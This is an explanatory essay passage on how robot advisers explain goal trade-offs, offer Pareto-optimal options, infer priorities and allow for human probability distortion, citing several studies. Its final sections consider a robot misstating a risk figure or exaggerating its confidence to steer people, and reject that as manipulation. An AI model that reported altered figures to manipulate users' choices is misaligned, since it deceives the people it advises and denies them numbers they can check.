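The method also becomes awkward with more than two goals. If two routes differ in time, collision risk and disturbance to office workers, no single number marks the point where the advice changes. The robot can hold the third goal fixed and report the break-even point for the other two, or describe the whole trade-off in a sentence.

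### Trade-off sentences

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a way for a robot to explain the tradeoffs in its plan. The robot delivers packages in a building and tries to limit travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. It chooses the plan with the lowest weighted total of the three. Then, for each goal that another plan could improve, it finds the best plan that does noticeably better on that goal. It fills in a template that states how much the other plan would improve that goal, how much it would worsen others, and that the gain is not worth the loss.

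An explanation that states amounts puts a limit on the robot's weights. In one of the paper's examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would mean 0.4 more collisions on average. If the routes differ only in time and collisions, the robot must treat one collision as equivalent to at least 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minutes. A person who counts a bump against a cardboard box as 1 minute can then tell that the robot gives collisions more weight than she does.

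An explanation that gives only the relative change in risk doesn't show how heavily the robot weighs a collision against time. For example, "This route is 2 minutes longer and halves the collision risk" could describe a fall from 10% to 5%, which implies that the robot treats a collision as at least as bad as a 40-minute delay, or a fall from 2% to 1%, which implies at least 200 minutes. The robot should give both risks instead of the word "halves".

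Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on screen with 99 people and a simulated robot. Each person received a price for every goal, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Half of the plans came from a robot with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw the alternatives and the trade-off sentences. These additions multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The coefficients of the statistical model imply the following rates for a typical participant and question.

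| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did slightly worse than chance at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were just as confident in those answers. This is strong evidence that a plan and its expected results are not enough to reveal a robot's goal weights.

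The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanatory sentences from the effect of showing alternatives, though. People who saw another route's time and collisions could add up its price and find it cheaper without reading why the robot had rejected it. They also had a price list, whereas few real users could say how many dollars they would pay to spare a colleague an interruption.

A robot may also need to explain its priorities when it refuses a request. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated firefighting game in which a robot refused to stop what it was doing to help the player. Players' trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when it did. How much the 38 players trusted the robot doesn't show whether they judged its refusal correctly. If an explanation reveals bad priorities,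 trust ought to recover more slowly.

### Several options, each best for somebody

The robot can leave the weighting to the person by offering several plans, each the best for some set of priorities. It would normally choose them from the Pareto-optimal plans, which no other plan beats on one goal without doing worse on another.

Trying out different weights and adding up the totals can miss some of these plans. Here are three invented routes.

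| Route | Time | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Ramp | 16 minutes | 7% |
| Courtyard | 20 minutes | 2% |

The corridor has a lower total than the ramp if each percentage point of risk counts as less than 2 minutes, and the courtyard does if each point counts as more than 0.8 minutes. At least one of these conditions holds for any weight, so the ramp never has the lowest total. Yet somebody who wants the safest route that takes at most 17 minutes should take the ramp.

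*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) describes a robot planner that avoids this gap. The planner multiplies a route's value on each goal by that goal's weight, scores the route by the largest result instead of the sum, and picks the route with the lowest score. With weights of 7 per minute and 16 per percentage point, the ramp scores 112, the courtyard 140 and the corridor 160, so the planner picks the ramp. For every Pareto-optimal route, some choice of weights makes the planner pick it.

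There may be hundreds of such routes, and people need help choosing among them. In radiotherapy, planners often adjust the weights, wait for a new plan and adjust them again. *Trading robustness* (2025) describes the alternative of calculating a range of plans in advance and letting the planner move between them on screen to see the trade-offs. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) uses the person's feedback to decide which routes to calculate next, and finds relevant ones in a few seconds on average. So far its tests have used simulated users with simple, consistent preferences, but a real wheelchair user may change her mind when she sees what she must give up for a smoother route.

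Other robots infer the weights from people's choices or demonstrations. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared six pairs of robot trajectories per task, and physical robots then used the priorities the program inferred. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a physical robot arm by hand as it carried a mug of coffee. In one version, the robot told them which goal it didn't understand, such as keeping away from a laptop, so they could demonstrate it. With both methods, people don't have to state a weight. For decision support, the robot should still tell the person what it has inferred in a form they can reject, such as "I think you would accept 2 extra minutes to stay off the grass."

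### How people weigh a stated probability

A person who knows the robot's goal weights may still treat its probability as larger or smaller than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for this in 1992, as part of cumulative prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. For losses, a person acts as if the probability p were

w(p) = p^δ ÷ [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

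They estimated δ at 0.69 from people's choices between gambles. With δ at 1, the formula would leave every probability unchanged.

| Stated chance of a loss | Treated as about |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 22% | 27% |
| 90% | 77% |

At the door, treating 22% as 27% lowers the break-even cost of an injury from 273 seconds to about 221, which changes the choice only for people whose own figure lies in between. The effect is larger at 5%. With an injury at 900 seconds, going in unprotected costs 45 seconds on average and gear costs 60, so she should leave the gear off. If she treats 5% as 11%, the expected loss seems to be 100 seconds and she puts it on. (The full theory also adjusts how large each loss feels, which these figures leave out.)

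In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) fitted the same theory to a driving survey. They asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people stopped even when accelerating was cheaper on average, with only a 5% chance that the light would turn red. This held whether they were told the chance was 5% or that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars. In the fitted model, drivers overestimated the chance of a red light.

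But a driver might also stop because running a red light can kill somebody, which the $500 doesn't include, and her choice would look the same. A robot that learns goal weights from choices has the same difficulty. If a person wears gear at a 5% danger, a robot that assumes she takes the figure at face value will infer that she considers an injury equivalent to more than 1,200 seconds. She may consider it equivalent to 900 and be overreacting to "5%". Once the robot adopts the inferred weight, it will recommend gear at 5% too, and she will take that as confirmation.

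### When the robot advises again and again

The 1992 formula describes people who read or hear a probability. People who learn the odds from experience tend to make the opposite error, choosing as if rare events were rarer than they are, as Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev reported in 2004. Small samples are part of the reason. If 5% of buildings are dangerous, 46% of people who search 15 will encounter no dangerous ones.

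Another task by Kwon and colleagues fits this pattern. Ten people built towers of cups with a physical robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. After ten practice rounds, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. Overweighting the 20% chance of success would have pushed them towards the unstable one. They may have underweighted a success they had rarely seen, or disliked taking the risk for an average gain of one point.

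The person at the door gets information from both the robot's reported probability and her own experience. On the first day, she reads "5%" and may put gear on needlessly. After 30 quiet buildings, her experience may outweigh the figure, and she may leave the gear off when the robot reports 10%.

Good advice can also look bad in hindsight. When the chance of danger is 22%, the robot is right to recommend gear, but 78% of the time the building is empty and the minute seems wasted. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated people who trust an adviser more when its advice turns out at least as well as the alternative, and less when it doesn't. When the adviser and the person were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their priorities matched. At lower levels of danger, caution gave better results in the long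 run but usually looked excessive at any one site. The simulation assumes that people judge advice this way and doesn't test how common that is.

A robot that advises repeatedly could counter both errors with a longer record than any one person has. For example, it could report that in 50 buildings at this level of danger, gear adds 50 minutes in total and prevents about 11 injuries, which would have added 165 minutes. It should give the current building's figure alongside the record, particularly after a run without injuries, because the record can't show that this building is different.

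### Correcting the person or manipulating her?

If designers know how people distort a probability, they could have the robot first distort it in the opposite direction. Under the 1992 formula, a person who hears "1.4%" acts as if the danger were 5%. A robot that believes the danger is 5% could therefore report 1.4%, and the person would correctly leave the gear off.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried something similar with a screen-based aid. They trained a model to predict when people change an answer after seeing advice, then used it to work out how exaggerating the aid's confidence should help people most. Participants identified painting styles, cities, sarcasm and incomes, and their final answers were more often right when they saw the exaggerated figures. In a follow-up in Britain on paintings and cities, accuracy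 was about 5 points higher than with the unexaggerated figures. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate, as one would expect if exaggeration mainly makes people follow advice more.

Vodrahalli and colleagues call the adjustment a possible "nudge" but agree that it can mislead users. They say their methods are not suitable for practical use, and they didn't study how people adapt over time.

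The best argument for adjusting the figure is that people then act on the true risk, which the robot was supposed to convey. No wording is neutral, since "78% safe" and "22% dangerous" can lead to different choices. But the exponent of 0.69 summarises a group, and, as with exaggerated confidence, the altered figure would mislead a person who does the arithmetic properly. If she counts an injury as 2,000 seconds, "1.4%" would persuade her to leave off gear she should wear. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that teams performed worse, in simulation and with real people, when the robot misjudged the person's attitude to risk. An adjustment set for her first day would also be wrong by her thirtieth building, when her error may have reversed.

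One way to tell help from manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if the robot disclosed it. Someone who learns that "1.4%" stands for 5% will convert it back, which brings back the distortion and gives her good reason to distrust the robot. But a robot can openly explain that it says "22 out of 100 buildings like this" because people find frequencies easier to use. In the screen-based experiment of *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), a calibrated frequency communicated the aid's confidence better than a calibrated probability did. Because the number is still true, she can check it, pass it to a colleague or apply her own priorities to it.

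By this test, a robot may choose among true wordings but may not change the number. It would still fail if it picked the true wording that gets the most compliance, because few designers would want it to announce that reason. The robot may also use what it knows about her biases to plan its own actions. In the cup-stacking task, the arm predicted that people would avoid the unstable tower and reached for different cups, which saved time without telling anyone anything false.

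At the door, the robot can reduce the distortion by doing the multiplication for her: "Gear takes 1 minute. Going in without it loses you 3 minutes 18 seconds on average, if an injury loses you 15 minutes." She then compares two times instead of judging what 22% means, and she can see from the last clause which assumption to change if she disagrees.
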